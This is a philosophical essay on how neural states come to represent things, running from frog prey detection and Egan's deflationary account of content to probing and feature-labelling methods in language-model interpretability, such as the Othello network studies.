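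She could add that "food" explains why it makes sense for a frog to snap at small dark moving things, while "small dark moving thing" doesn't. Suppose a meal benefits the frog nine times as much as a wasted snap harms it. If the chance that a target is food is *p*, then snapping benefits the frog on average when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is more than one in ten. So a frog could do well with a detector that was wrong most of the time, but we can't see why without knowing what counts as an error.

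Biologists distinguish proximate explanations of how an animal comes to do something from ultimate explanations of why the ability evolved. Schulte's test favours "small dark moving thing" if the best explanation of the snap is proximate, but it supports "food" much more strongly if ultimate explanations count. The test doesn't settle which kind of explanation determines content, which is much of what Schulte and Millikan disagree about.

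Withrington accepts the idea behind the test and agrees that nutrition belongs only in the ultimate explanation, but thinks Schulte and Neander have misread the scientists. Ewert and others describe frogs and toads as recognising *prey* by means of small moving stimuli. For example, Ewert wrote that a toad takes a dummy for "a prey animal". On this view, which Withrington also defended in *Frogs recognize prey* (2024), the content is "prey", and a frog that leaps at dangled meat is mistaken even though the meat would feed it.

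The scientists' vocabulary is weaker evidence than this suggests. Ewert prefers "prey detector" to "worm detector" because the cells' output measures how likely a stimulus is to fit the toad's prey category, which Ewert's experiments define by what toads try to catch. Cardboard moving lengthwise fits that category very well. "Prey" in this sense is close to Neander's content, although the remark about the dummy suggests the ordinary sense, in which cardboard isn't prey.

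### Pellets, meat and beetles

The candidates agree about most of what an animal meets in the wild, but they disagree about which of the following cases are errors:

| What sets off the snap | "Fly" | "Food" | "Prey animal" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edible beetle walking past | Error | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A dark scrap of meat on a string | Error | Accurate | Error | Accurate |
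| A lead pellet rolling past | Error | Error | Error | Accurate |
| An electrode in the tectum, with nothing in view | Error | Error | Error | Error |

If the content is "small dark moving thing", misrepresentation is still possible, but only when something interferes with the mechanism or it malfunctions. A healthy frog that swallowed pellets all day would represent each one accurately. This seems odd if we are thinking about the frog's welfare, but not if we want to know whether its eyes are working.

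Egan thinks the choice of content depends on what we want to explain. In the comments on her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says a theorist may interpret the frog's state as meaning "fly" to explain the frog's role in its environmental niche, "food" to explain how the process helps the frog survive, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. The state correlates with all three. A reader objected that calling it a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan agreed that theorists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of content, but denied that their explanation must also use content.

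"Fly" seems the weakest of Egan's three candidates. An account of the frog's niche should list the beetles and worms it eats as well as the flies, and it isn't clear that such an account needs to cover what the frog's neurons represent.

Collier also accepts more than one content, but doesn't make content depend on what anyone wants to explain. When T5.2 cells fire, prey and wormlike things are both more likely to be present, so the firing carries information about both, in much the same sense of "information" that Shea uses. Because selection favoured the cells for both correlations, Collier concludes that they represent both. The content "wormlike" helps to explain how the circuit works, a question for Marr's algorithmic level, while "prey" helps to explain why the circuit is tuned as it is, a question for the computational level.

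Millikan's and Neander's theories each draw on more than one explanatory level. To apply Millikan's theory, we have to know which mechanism uses the signal, which is partly a fact about the toad's internal procedure. Neander's theory depends on what the circuit evolved to respond to, so the current procedure alone doesn't determine what the signal represents.

Collier's proposal also makes the pellet less puzzling. The frog's state could be accurate about a small moving thing but inaccurate about prey, just as someone who takes an actor for a police officer is right about the uniform but wrong about the job. Artiga warns against accepting all the candidate contents, because a dragonfly's target-detecting neurons would then represent a black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito, and no scientist describes them like that. Collier avoids this by keeping only contents that help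 explain something, which makes the view closer to Egan's than it first appears.

The frog also differs from the person, who can find out that the officer is an actor and still believe that he is wearing a uniform. If nothing in the frog ever separates "small moving thing" from "prey", its state arguably has one content, which we can describe in two ways.

Experiments on learning give some reason to distinguish the cells' preferred stimulus from food. Hand-fed toads lose their usual selectivity and come to treat large moving things, including the hand, as prey. Ewert suggests that this happens because learning weakens the inhibition that normally reaches the tectum. Training changes the cells' preferred stimulus, but the toad still gets food by responding to the new one. "Food" therefore describes what stayed the same and explains why the change was useful. Neander can allow for this change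 because she thinks learning, as well as evolution, can change what the cells have the function of responding to. The experiments fit both her view, on which the content itself has changed, and Millikan's, on which the toad has found a new way of detecting what its state was about all along.

So Millikan and Neander can agree about what triggers the snap, what the toad gains from it and how training changes the trigger. They contradict each other about the pellet only if the toad's state has just one accuracy condition, and the experiments give little reason to insist that it does. "Food" and "wormlike thing" can both be right if they answer different questions.

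Either of them is harder to reconcile with Egan, because both think the toad's state would have its content even if nobody wanted to explain anything about toads. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander doubts that a view like Egan's is a stable alternative to the traditional positions. If something about the toad makes "wormlike" the right description for someone studying its visual system, philosophers could try to identify it in a naturalistic theory of content. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the toad represents anything.

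## Is content part of the explanation or a description added to it?

Egan can agree with Neander that something about the toad makes "wormlike" a useful description of its neural state. But Egan thinks scientists can state the relevant facts, and explain how the toad catches its prey, without saying that any state in its brain is about anything outside the brain. On her view, a phrase like "represents worms" belongs to a gloss, an informal commentary that shows what the theory explains. She set out this view in the 2014 paper *How to Think about Mental Content* and defended it at length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

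### Reaching for a cup

One of Egan's main examples is a theory of reaching by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. It divides the task into three computations:

1. The brain works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles.
2. It subtracts the hand's position from the target's position. The result, called the difference vector, gives the distance and direction the hand has to move.
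3. It converts the difference vector into changes in the angles of the joints.

Suppose the brain measures positions in centimetres rightward and forward from a point below the eyes. The cup is at (30, 20) and the hand is at (10, 5), so the second computation is

(30, 20) − (10, 5) = (20, 15).

The hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 forward, which is 25 centimetres in a straight line. The brain keeps updating this difference as the hand moves. The difference is (8, 6) when the hand is at (22, 14), and (0, 0) when it reaches the cup.

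Nothing about subtraction restricts it to hands and cups. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same computation to find buried treasure. If the treasure is 30 miles east and 20 miles north of the home port, and the ship is 10 miles east and 5 miles north of it, the ship has to go 20 miles east and 15 miles north. A copy of the brain's subtraction circuit could do this job in an autopilot:

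| State | Mathematical content | Cognitive content in reaching | Cognitive content in the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (30, 20) | The cup's position | The treasure's position |
| Second input | (10, 5) | The hand's position | The ship's position |
| Output | (20, 15) | The movement the hand needs to make | The course to the treasure |

Mathematical content consists of the inputs and outputs of the function a mechanism computes. It stays the same when the circuit moves from the arm to the ship. Cognitive content depends on what the circuit helps to do. In a setting where its output helped with nothing, the circuit would still subtract but would have no cognitive content.

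### What belongs to the theory

Egan's "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it, the vehicles the algorithm operates on, and how neurons realize them. It also includes general facts about the system's normal environment. In Marr's theory, one such fact is that matter is cohesive, so the distance to a surface usually varies smoothly from one point to the next.

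In the reaching example, the first input normally matches the cup's position, the second matches the hand's, and the later stages move the hand by the amount the circuit outputs. Since (10, 5) + (20, 15) = (30, 20), the hand arrives at the cup. This explanation relies on causes, correlations and a subtraction, but not on the claim that a state is about the cup. Egan thinks this kind of explanation, with the details filled in, is all we strictly need to account for the system's success.

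People usually start by asking how someone can see where a cup is and pick it up, and an account of vectors and joint angles doesn't obviously answer that question. Saying that a state represents the cup's position connects the account to the question. It also helps readers keep track of a long process and can stand in for parts of the theory that scientists haven't worked out yet.

A gloss still has to fit the facts. Egan says we couldn't interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index unless they tracked the stock market. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the ability we are explaining. But she thinks several interpretations will usually meet both conditions, and that theorists choose among them according to their question and audience, as they did with "edge" and "edgedow".

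The theory proper covers all three of Marr's levels, including his question about why the function suits the task. So on Egan's view, even a complete account at every level wouldn't fix a state's cognitive content. It would limit the possible contents, and the purpose of the explanation would determine which of them is assigned to the state.

### How a state can be wrong

Egan allows for two kinds of error. In the first, the mechanism malfunctions. Suppose the circuit outputs (24, 18) instead of (20, 15). The hand goes to (34, 23), which is 5 centimetres past the cup, because the circuit got the subtraction wrong.

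In the second case, the mechanism computes its usual function, but in unusual circumstances this isn't enough for the task. Egan's examples are a shadow that someone mistakes for an edge in low light, and an Ames room, which is built to look like a different shape than it is. The same would happen in reaching if the person wore glasses that shifted the view 6 centimetres to the right. The first input would be (36, 20), the circuit would compute (36, 20) − (10, 5) = (26, 15), and the hand would land 6 centimetres to the right of the cup. The theorist can say that the brain misrepresented the cup's position even though the subtraction was correct.

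The hand misses the cup whether or not anyone is trying to explain reaching, so Egan doesn't have to treat the failure itself as a matter of interpretation. But which state we call inaccurate depends on our interests. We could say that the first input misrepresents the cup's position, or that it accurately represents the direction of the light entering the eye and later stages rely on it when they shouldn't. Someone studying reaching would probably prefer the first description, and someone studying the glasses might prefer the second.

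Shea would say that the first description is correct because a match with the cup's position explains successful reaching. Egan can accept this explanation without accepting that it gives the state a condition for accuracy.

### Fodor and Chomsky

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote in 2008 that cognitive science is mostly about "intentional states as such", meaning states that have content. Egan takes this to imply that a state's content is essential to it, so a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. She says that people with this view also expect some natural relation, such as causation or evolutionary function, to determine each content. The circuit in the arm and its copy in the ship contain different kinds of state on Fodor's view, but Egan thinks they contain the same kind of state with different glosses.

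Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that this assumes what Egan needs to prove, because Fodor and Egan disagree about whether two physically similar states in different systems are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where someone puts it.

Egan says that a property is essential only relative to a way of sorting things. We can sort McClamrock's two carburettor valves, for example, by shape or by position. The sailor example shows that scientists can sort states by the function they help to compute, and Egan gives a good reason for doing so, which is that it lets them apply mathematics they already understand. But the example doesn't show that they never need to sort states by cognitive content.

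The linguist Noam Chomsky disagrees with Fodor much more radically. Discussing experiments on how people see cubes and how frogs see flies, Chomsky wrote in 1995 that "no notion like 'content', or 'representation of', figures within the theory". On this view, "edge representation" names a type of internal structure without implying that the structure has any relation to edges. It also treats talk of error, or of a visual system solving a problem, as a reflection of human interests and not as part of the science.

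Egan agrees with Chomsky that we should distinguish a theory from its informal presentation, but in 2014 she gave two reasons for rejecting his conclusion. The first was that computational theories treat internal states as representing mathematical objects, such as vectors. The second was that seeing and grasping are abilities, which one can exercise well or badly. If we removed all mention of edges and cups, we couldn't show that the theory explained those abilities.

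### Does the circuit represent numbers?

In *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), Facchin argues that Egan only moved the traditional problems from cognitive content to mathematical content. Egan keeps cognitive content outside the theory, so it can depend on our interests without making the science unscientific. But mathematical content is part of the theory, so Facchin thinks Egan needs to explain what gives a state one mathematical content rather than another.

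Suppose a device adds any two numbers from 1 to 9. We can also interpret its states as US presidents, in order of office. When the device adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it then also maps Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. Knowing which function a device computes doesn't always settle what its states represent either. For example, a device that swaps high and low voltages computes "not" whether high means true or false.

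Facchin also suspects a version of the circle that Shagrir noticed, in which computation and content each depend on the other.

According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses strange interpretations like these in her book because they explain nothing. She says mathematical content serves to describe the causal organization behind the ability we want to explain. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan calls this content a "trivial consequence" of describing a system as computing a function. Orlandi reports that Egan's book compares such descriptions to measurement. The number seven is useful for picking out a mass of seven grams, but the mass has no special relation to the number.

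This is a good answer to most of Facchin's argument. In millimetres, the subtraction for reaching is (300, 200) − (100, 50) = (200, 150). It would be strange to ask whether the circuit *really* represents 20 or 200, since both descriptions capture the same pattern of causes and effects. We can also describe the adding device's pattern using presidents, but only because we have numbered them. This answer also removes the circularity, because the causal organization comes first and the numbers describe it.

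But the answer weakens Egan's first reason for rejecting Chomsky's view, because Chomsky could also accept that the states represent vectors if they do so only in the sense that a stone's mass represents seven. Orlandi asks whether something this thin deserves to be called content. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, quotes a passage from Egan's book conceding that those who would eliminate content, including Chomsky, are in a sense right. Egan writes there that if our abilities have a naturalistic explanation, representation and content will eventually drop out of it. Her remaining disagreement with Chomsky is mostly about how much the gloss matters.

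Facchin's other objection is that scientists sometimes need cognitive content to explain mistakes. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that an image-classifying network confidently gets wrong. The same altered image often causes the same error in networks with different weights and numbers of layers. Facchin argues that mathematical content can't explain this shared error, because the networks' mathematical contents differ.

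This argument infers too much about the functions the networks compute from their internal values. Two networks can have different weights but give nearly the same outputs for the same images. Similar overall functions might explain why the networks make the same mistakes.

Facchin adds that the explanations researchers have proposed refer to cognitive content. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that networks rely on patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary pictures but disrupted by slight alterations. This explanation seems to fit Egan's theory proper quite well, because it concerns correlations between image patterns and correct labels. Facchin doubts that facts about the environment can help, since altered images still fool networks trained on different sets of pictures. But two large sets of ordinary photographs of dogs and cats could easily contain the same patterns.

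Another explanation, from Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, is harder to restate without content. They showed people altered images and asked which label a machine would choose, and people did much better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing, as when they see a plush tiger, but that networks don't. Egan could treat this as a placeholder for a theory nobody has completed. Facchin rejects that option, arguing that engineers already know what function the network computes. Engineers know every weight, but knowing the weights doesn't give them a description of the function that anyone can understand.

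### Face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's conditions for including content in a theory but argues that some content meets them. The evidence comes from a macaque study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who marked landmarks, such as the hairline and the eyes, on photographs of 200 faces. From these and other measurements they derived 25 numbers describing a face's shape and 25 describing its appearance, including the texture and colour of the skin. They showed the macaques computer-generated faces with random values for all 50 numbers and recorded how individual cells responded.

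Each cell approximately computed a dot product, multiplying each of the face's numbers by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a face has only four numbers, (2, 1, 3, 0), where the first two describe shape and the last two describe appearance. A cell with weights (1, 2, 0, 0) responds to shape and outputs 2 + 2 = 4. A cell with weights (0, 0, 1, 2) responds to appearance and outputs 3 + 0 = 3. If the third number rises from 3 to 5, the second cell's output rises to 5 and the first cell's stays at 4.

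Heemskerk argues that both types of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. But the two cells in the example give different outputs for the same face. "Dot product" describes how each cell combines its inputs, and its weights determine which function it computes.

Heemskerk expects this reply and answers that no mathematical principle explains the weights, which reflect the features of the face that affect the cell, and that we can't explain how the animal recognizes faces if we leave those features out. That seems right, but Egan doesn't leave them out, because her theory proper includes causal facts such as which features affect which cells. Heemskerk would have to show that the explanation must say that a cell represents the shape of a face, not just that it responds to that shape.

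Heemskerk also argues from the fact that researchers can often extract more information from neural activity than the brain can. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it connects to respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. A researcher could use the first neuron's firing rate to distinguish the colours, but the neurons it connects to couldn't. Heemskerk therefore limits a state's content to what the system can both detect and later decode.

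This limit doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and it rules out many irrelevant correlations. Faces usually appear with hands, for example, but the cells don't detect hands. Heemskerk also argues that any change in content within the limit would change the system. Suppose all faces became flat but each gave off its own sound, and the cells for shape came to carry information about the sounds instead. The animal would then either stop recognizing faces or have to recognize them in a different way.

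However, the cells in this example now receive different signals, which could explain the change in the system without appeal to content. Egan's argument concerns a mechanism that keeps working as before while its cognitive content changes, for example when someone moves the subtraction circuit to a ship.

Heemskerk's limit also leaves more than one candidate for what a cell represents. Chang and Tsao measured shape from photographs, so a cell that carried information about the shape of a face also carried information about the shape of its image. Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy as harmless, but choosing between an object and its image is one of the oldest problems for theories of content. Heemskerk also concedes that "face" is a gloss, since Chang and Tsao never define it precisely, and that only their technical notions of shape and appearance belong to the theory. So the description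 most people would give of a "face cell" is an addition to the theory rather than part of it, as Egan would say.

### Are the vehicles real if the contents aren't?

Egan is a realist about vehicles. She compares them to genes, which biologists pick out by what they do, ignoring many chemical details. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that she can combine this with her view that content lies outside the theory. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with something, such as the position of a cue, and provisionally treating the activity as a representation of that thing. They may later decide that the timing of a cell's spikes matters more than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Since content guides this process throughout, Mace and Roskies think it is artificial to exclude it from the theory. They expect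 Egan's position to collapse into realism about both vehicles and contents, or into the view that both depend on our purposes.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says things like the position of a cue are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". The relation between these determinants and neural activity belongs in the theory. Provisional content can help scientists find a vehicle, but that doesn't make the content part of the finished explanation. She adds that theorists want their theories to apply in environments where the original gloss wouldn't make sense.

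Egan is right to distinguish how scientists find a vehicle from what makes it a vehicle. Mace and Roskies could instead ask whether our purposes determine which vehicles there are. Suppose a neuron's spike count varies with a ball's distance, and the timing of its first spike varies with the ball's speed. We might group the neuron's activity by spike count to explain reaching, and by timing to explain catching. If some later stages of processing respond to the count and others to the timing, both groupings are real, and our purposes only determine which one we mention. Egan can accept this, although it means one stretch of neural activity may contain several overlapping vehicles.

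Egan's realism is also limited by her view that a structure counts as a representation only if an interpretation gives it content. Without one, she holds, it would be a mere "causal relay". So the structure and its effects are real whatever theorists say, but its status as a representation depends on their interpretation. This view is consistent, but many self-described realists about representations would want more.

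The same condition applies to artificial networks. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan allows that a pattern of activity in a network's hidden units can be a representation if it contributes to the network's ability and theorists assign it a content. Her earlier *Reply to Matthen* is more sceptical and lists parallel distributed processing networks, an early type of neural network, among the systems whose structures can't naturally be interpreted as representations.

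In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues against Egan that computational models are too idealized to support realism even about vehicles. For example, real neurons are noisy, but the mathematics of Marr's filter includes no noise. Egan answers that a description can be approximately true of a noisy system. If noise meant that brains don't literally compute, laptops wouldn't either.

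### Choosing the relevant facts

The theory proper is supposed to include facts about the environment without interpreting any states. But the input for the cup's position correlates with many things, including the pattern of light in the eye and the position of the cup's shadow. A commenter on the Brains Blog asked how a theorist could pick the relevant correlations without already having an interpretation of what the state tracks.

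Egan replied that the theorist starts with an ability, looks for conditions in the environment that accompany its successful exercise, and tests hypotheses about which of them the internal states track. This works well for reaching, because we can describe success as the hand closing around the cup, without mentioning content. We can then move the lamp to shift the shadow and check whether the hand follows the cup or the shadow.

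Success is harder to describe this way when the ability is itself representational, such as knowing the layout of a room. As with prey-catching, Egan allows content in the description of the ability but not in the explanation, because we can't explain how representation arises if we assume it from the start. She compares this to explaining life through molecular processes that involve no special life force.

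The comparison with biochemistry supports Egan's view of what a good explanation looks like. But a theory that explains without mentioning content doesn't show that our states aren't really about anything, just as biochemistry doesn't show that organisms aren't really alive. Chirimuuta similarly argues that if we restrict scientific explanations to causal relations from the start, the absence of content from them isn't a discovery. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that we don't have to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures of the mind, and that she is criticizing a philosophical picture that mixes them.

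Egan also told the commenter that explanatory relevance is "in part, a pragmatic notion". The commenter took this to mean that our interests affect the whole theory, not only the gloss. Egan's best defence is probably that we choose which ability to study, but once we have chosen reaching, our interests don't determine whether the hand follows the cup or the shadow.

Someone like Shea could defend content in the same way. We choose to explain reaching, but once we have, it may not be up to us whether the state is about the cup or the shadow. To resist this defense, Egan needs cases where several contents remain possible after we have settled which ability to explain. Her interplanetary textbook is meant to be such a case, though a realist can still say that the first edition was correct.

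## How do researchers test what a network's feature is about?

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a toad's brain. Different tests can still suggest different contents for the same internal state, even though this access ought to make content fairly easy to identify if it depended only on facts inside the system.

Researchers commonly use four kinds of test. They look for the inputs that activate the feature most. They train a probe, a simple model, to predict a property from the network's activations. They perform a causal intervention, changing the feature and observing what happens downstream. Or they describe the feature by the words it makes the network more likely to produce.

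### Information that is present, usable or used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". Some mean that a state contains information, some that the information is in a usable form, and some that the system uses it.

A state carries information about a property whenever the two correlate, which is roughly Shea's sense of the word. Signals from the retina carry information about whether an animal is looking at a cat, since the rest of the brain works this out from them. But no simple calculation on those signals gives the answer, so the information isn't yet in a usable form. Later stages of vision can't add information about the cat, but they can make it easier to read. Information can also be easy to read without affecting anything. For example, a rat's brain might register the texture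 of a maze's walls in a form that is easy to read, and the rat might still choose its route without using that information.

Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most to learn what information is present. If a linear probe, which only weights the activations and adds them up, can recover that information, this suggests that the network could use it too, assuming its later layers can do at least as much as the probe. To show that the network does use the information, researchers generally have to change the activations and see whether its output changes.

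None of these tests is enough to establish what a state represents. If a cell in the visual cortex represented everything it correlated with, it would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture all at once. Looking for usable information gives a narrower answer, but the researcher has to decide which tasks matter and what the system can decode. A state's effects don't show what it is about either. A stroke can change how an animal catches prey without representing anything, and after experiments showed which cells make a frog snap, philosophers still disagreed about whether those cells represent food.

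Researchers' published evidence doesn't always meet their own standard for what counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some said they think of representations as states a system uses but publish work that shows only that information is usable, and nobody reported the reverse.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Researchers usually label a feature (in the vehicle sense) by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages that activate the feature most, and asking another language model what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two that use the model's outputs instead.

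A language model's last step turns its internal state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) it can produce. One method applies this step directly to the feature's direction and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. A second method increases the feature's activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, another language model then turns the list into a label. The first method needs only one matrix multiplication, but it doesn't change anything in the network, so only the second is a causal intervention.

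A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can differ from one based on the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, one feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so a label based on inputs would mention business. When researchers increase its activation, the model produces text about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

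They tested the methods on about 12,000 features from four language models. Some were single neurons, and others were directions found by sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many parts that are rarely active. Each label faced two tests:

- In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
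- In the output test, the researchers turned up the feature and, separately, two random ones. A language model then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

Labels based on inputs usually did better on the first test and labels based on outputs did better on the second, often by a large margin. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both.

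The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41%, the labels were similar. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. For example, one feature responded to mentions of notable places, organisations and events, but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose. Since all these labels had passed the tests, careless labelling probably doesn't fully explain the disagreements.

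Some features are "dead", meaning that nothing in the body of text activates them, so the usual method can't label them. Using the output methods as a guide, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), but only 9% of those from the layers' own outputs. So a record of when a feature is active can depend heavily on which texts the researchers used.

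An input label is close to Neander's approach in the dispute about the toad, and an output label seems closer to Millikan's. But an output label for the toad's cells would be something like "turn and snap", whereas Millikan thinks the cells represent whatever has to be there for snapping to succeed. Similarly, "war" describes what the model tends to say when the feature is active. The feature's content would be a condition under which saying it is right, such as that the text concerns the kind of rivalry people call a war. The combined label comes close to this condition, but neither list of words states it directly.

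Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that a feature's causal role, which includes both what activates it and how it affects outputs, determines which concept it represents. This is a claim about what fixes content, as well as a reason to use both methods. Their experiments support the methods but don't test the claim, because a label could predict a feature's causes and effects very well even if those don't give the feature its content.

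### What a probe's score means

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) explains probes using the example of a model that translates between English and French. To test whether the first layer carries information about the input's language, researchers train a small classifier to answer "English" or "French" from that layer's activations. If the classifier does well on sentences it hasn't seen, the layer carries that information.

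A powerful probe may succeed by computing something that the network never computes. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where a clever person's success in following the clues doesn't show that you can follow them. Researchers therefore prefer small, linear probes. They may also shuffle the labels at random and discard any type of probe that can still learn them, because such a probe must be memorising the labels. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the information could be in a form that the probe can't decode.

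A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. For example, probes that could tell true statements from false ones did much worse on negated versions of the same statements. Yetman replies that such a probe still finds information about truth, even if the activations correlate more directly with something else. This is right about information, but it doesn't help much in deciding what a state represents, which often requires choosing among several correlated properties.

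Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that we can't interpret a probe's score without two reference points. The floor is how well we could predict the property from some simple part of the input. The ceiling is how well we could predict it from the whole input. The useful figure is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained a network to combine the results of several studies and probed it for the studies' total precision. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 78%, of the distance from floor to ceiling on the original data, and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 82%, on the new data. Despite the lower score, the network represented about as much of the information available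 to it as before.

### Harding's criteria

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for testing a claim that activations represent some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

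A probe can test the first. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once we know *h*:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If half the subjects are singular, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether a subject is singular, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

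To test the second criterion, we remove the information and see whether the network does worse. We don't know how the later layers use the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The removal must make the predictions of every successful and plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for *other* properties about the same. Otherwise, an attempt to erase information about whether a noun is plural might also scramble information about the sentence's grammar, and we wouldn't know which change had affected the output.

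The output also has to get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes these to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the information about number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may have got worse, but it can still tell singular from plural.

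The third criterion concerns misrepresentation. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activations until probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing the probes' other predictions. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that is evidence that it had misrepresented the word.

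Yetman thinks it is wrong to tie misrepresentation so closely to failure. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that is accurate only about motorways is good enough for a driver who stays on them. This is a problem for Harding's third test, because if a later layer compensated for an error, correcting the error would make the output worse and the test would miss the misrepresentation. Yetman's solution is to leave misrepresentation out of the conditions for being a representation. That may be enough to decide whether a state represents anything, which is Yetman's question, but we can't choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing" without asking when the state would be wrong.

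Harding doesn't claim that the criteria always pick out a single content. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

### Iterative null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection is a popular way to remove information from activations. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, then delete the part of each activation that the probe relies on. They train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

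Harding points out that the information may not be gone, since non-linear probes can sometimes find it. If the network's later layers also read it non-linearly, they could keep using it.

The method can also damage other information. Suppose a layer contains just two numbers, and for the sentence about John they are (2, −1). One probe classifies "waltzes" as a noun if the first number is positive. Another classifies "danced" as a verb if the sum of the two numbers is positive, as it is here (2 − 1 = 1). To remove the information about "waltzes", the method sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, −1). The sum is now −1, so the second probe no longer classifies "danced" as a verb. If BERT's judgement of the sentence changes, we can't tell which word was responsible. As the example shows, this problem can arise whenever the two probes' directions aren't at right angles, though Harding describes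 it as arising when the probes rely on overlapping sets of directions.

Another method is to replace the activations for one sentence with those for a second sentence that differs only in the property of interest. This avoids deleting anything, but it assumes that the network represented the second sentence correctly, so it can't show on its own that the network misrepresented the first. Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps and penalising any step that alters the predictions of probes for other properties. That seems better, although it protects only the properties researchers thought to probe for.

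### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The best-known use of these tests involves a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves such as "E3" and "D3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Yetman reports that 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal, and that a version trained without a quarter of the possible games still reached 99.98%, so the network can't just have memorised its training data.

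Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well. When the researchers edited the activations so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the edited board. These results suggested that the network represents black and white discs non-linearly, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a non-linear probe might have computed the board state itself.

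Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the accuracies they report:

| Probe | Earliest layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37% | 37% |
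| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of these numbers gives their product. So a network could hold both facts in an easily readable form and a linear probe for colour would still fail. The score of 75% fits this explanation. About 46% of the squares are empty on average over a 60-move game, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

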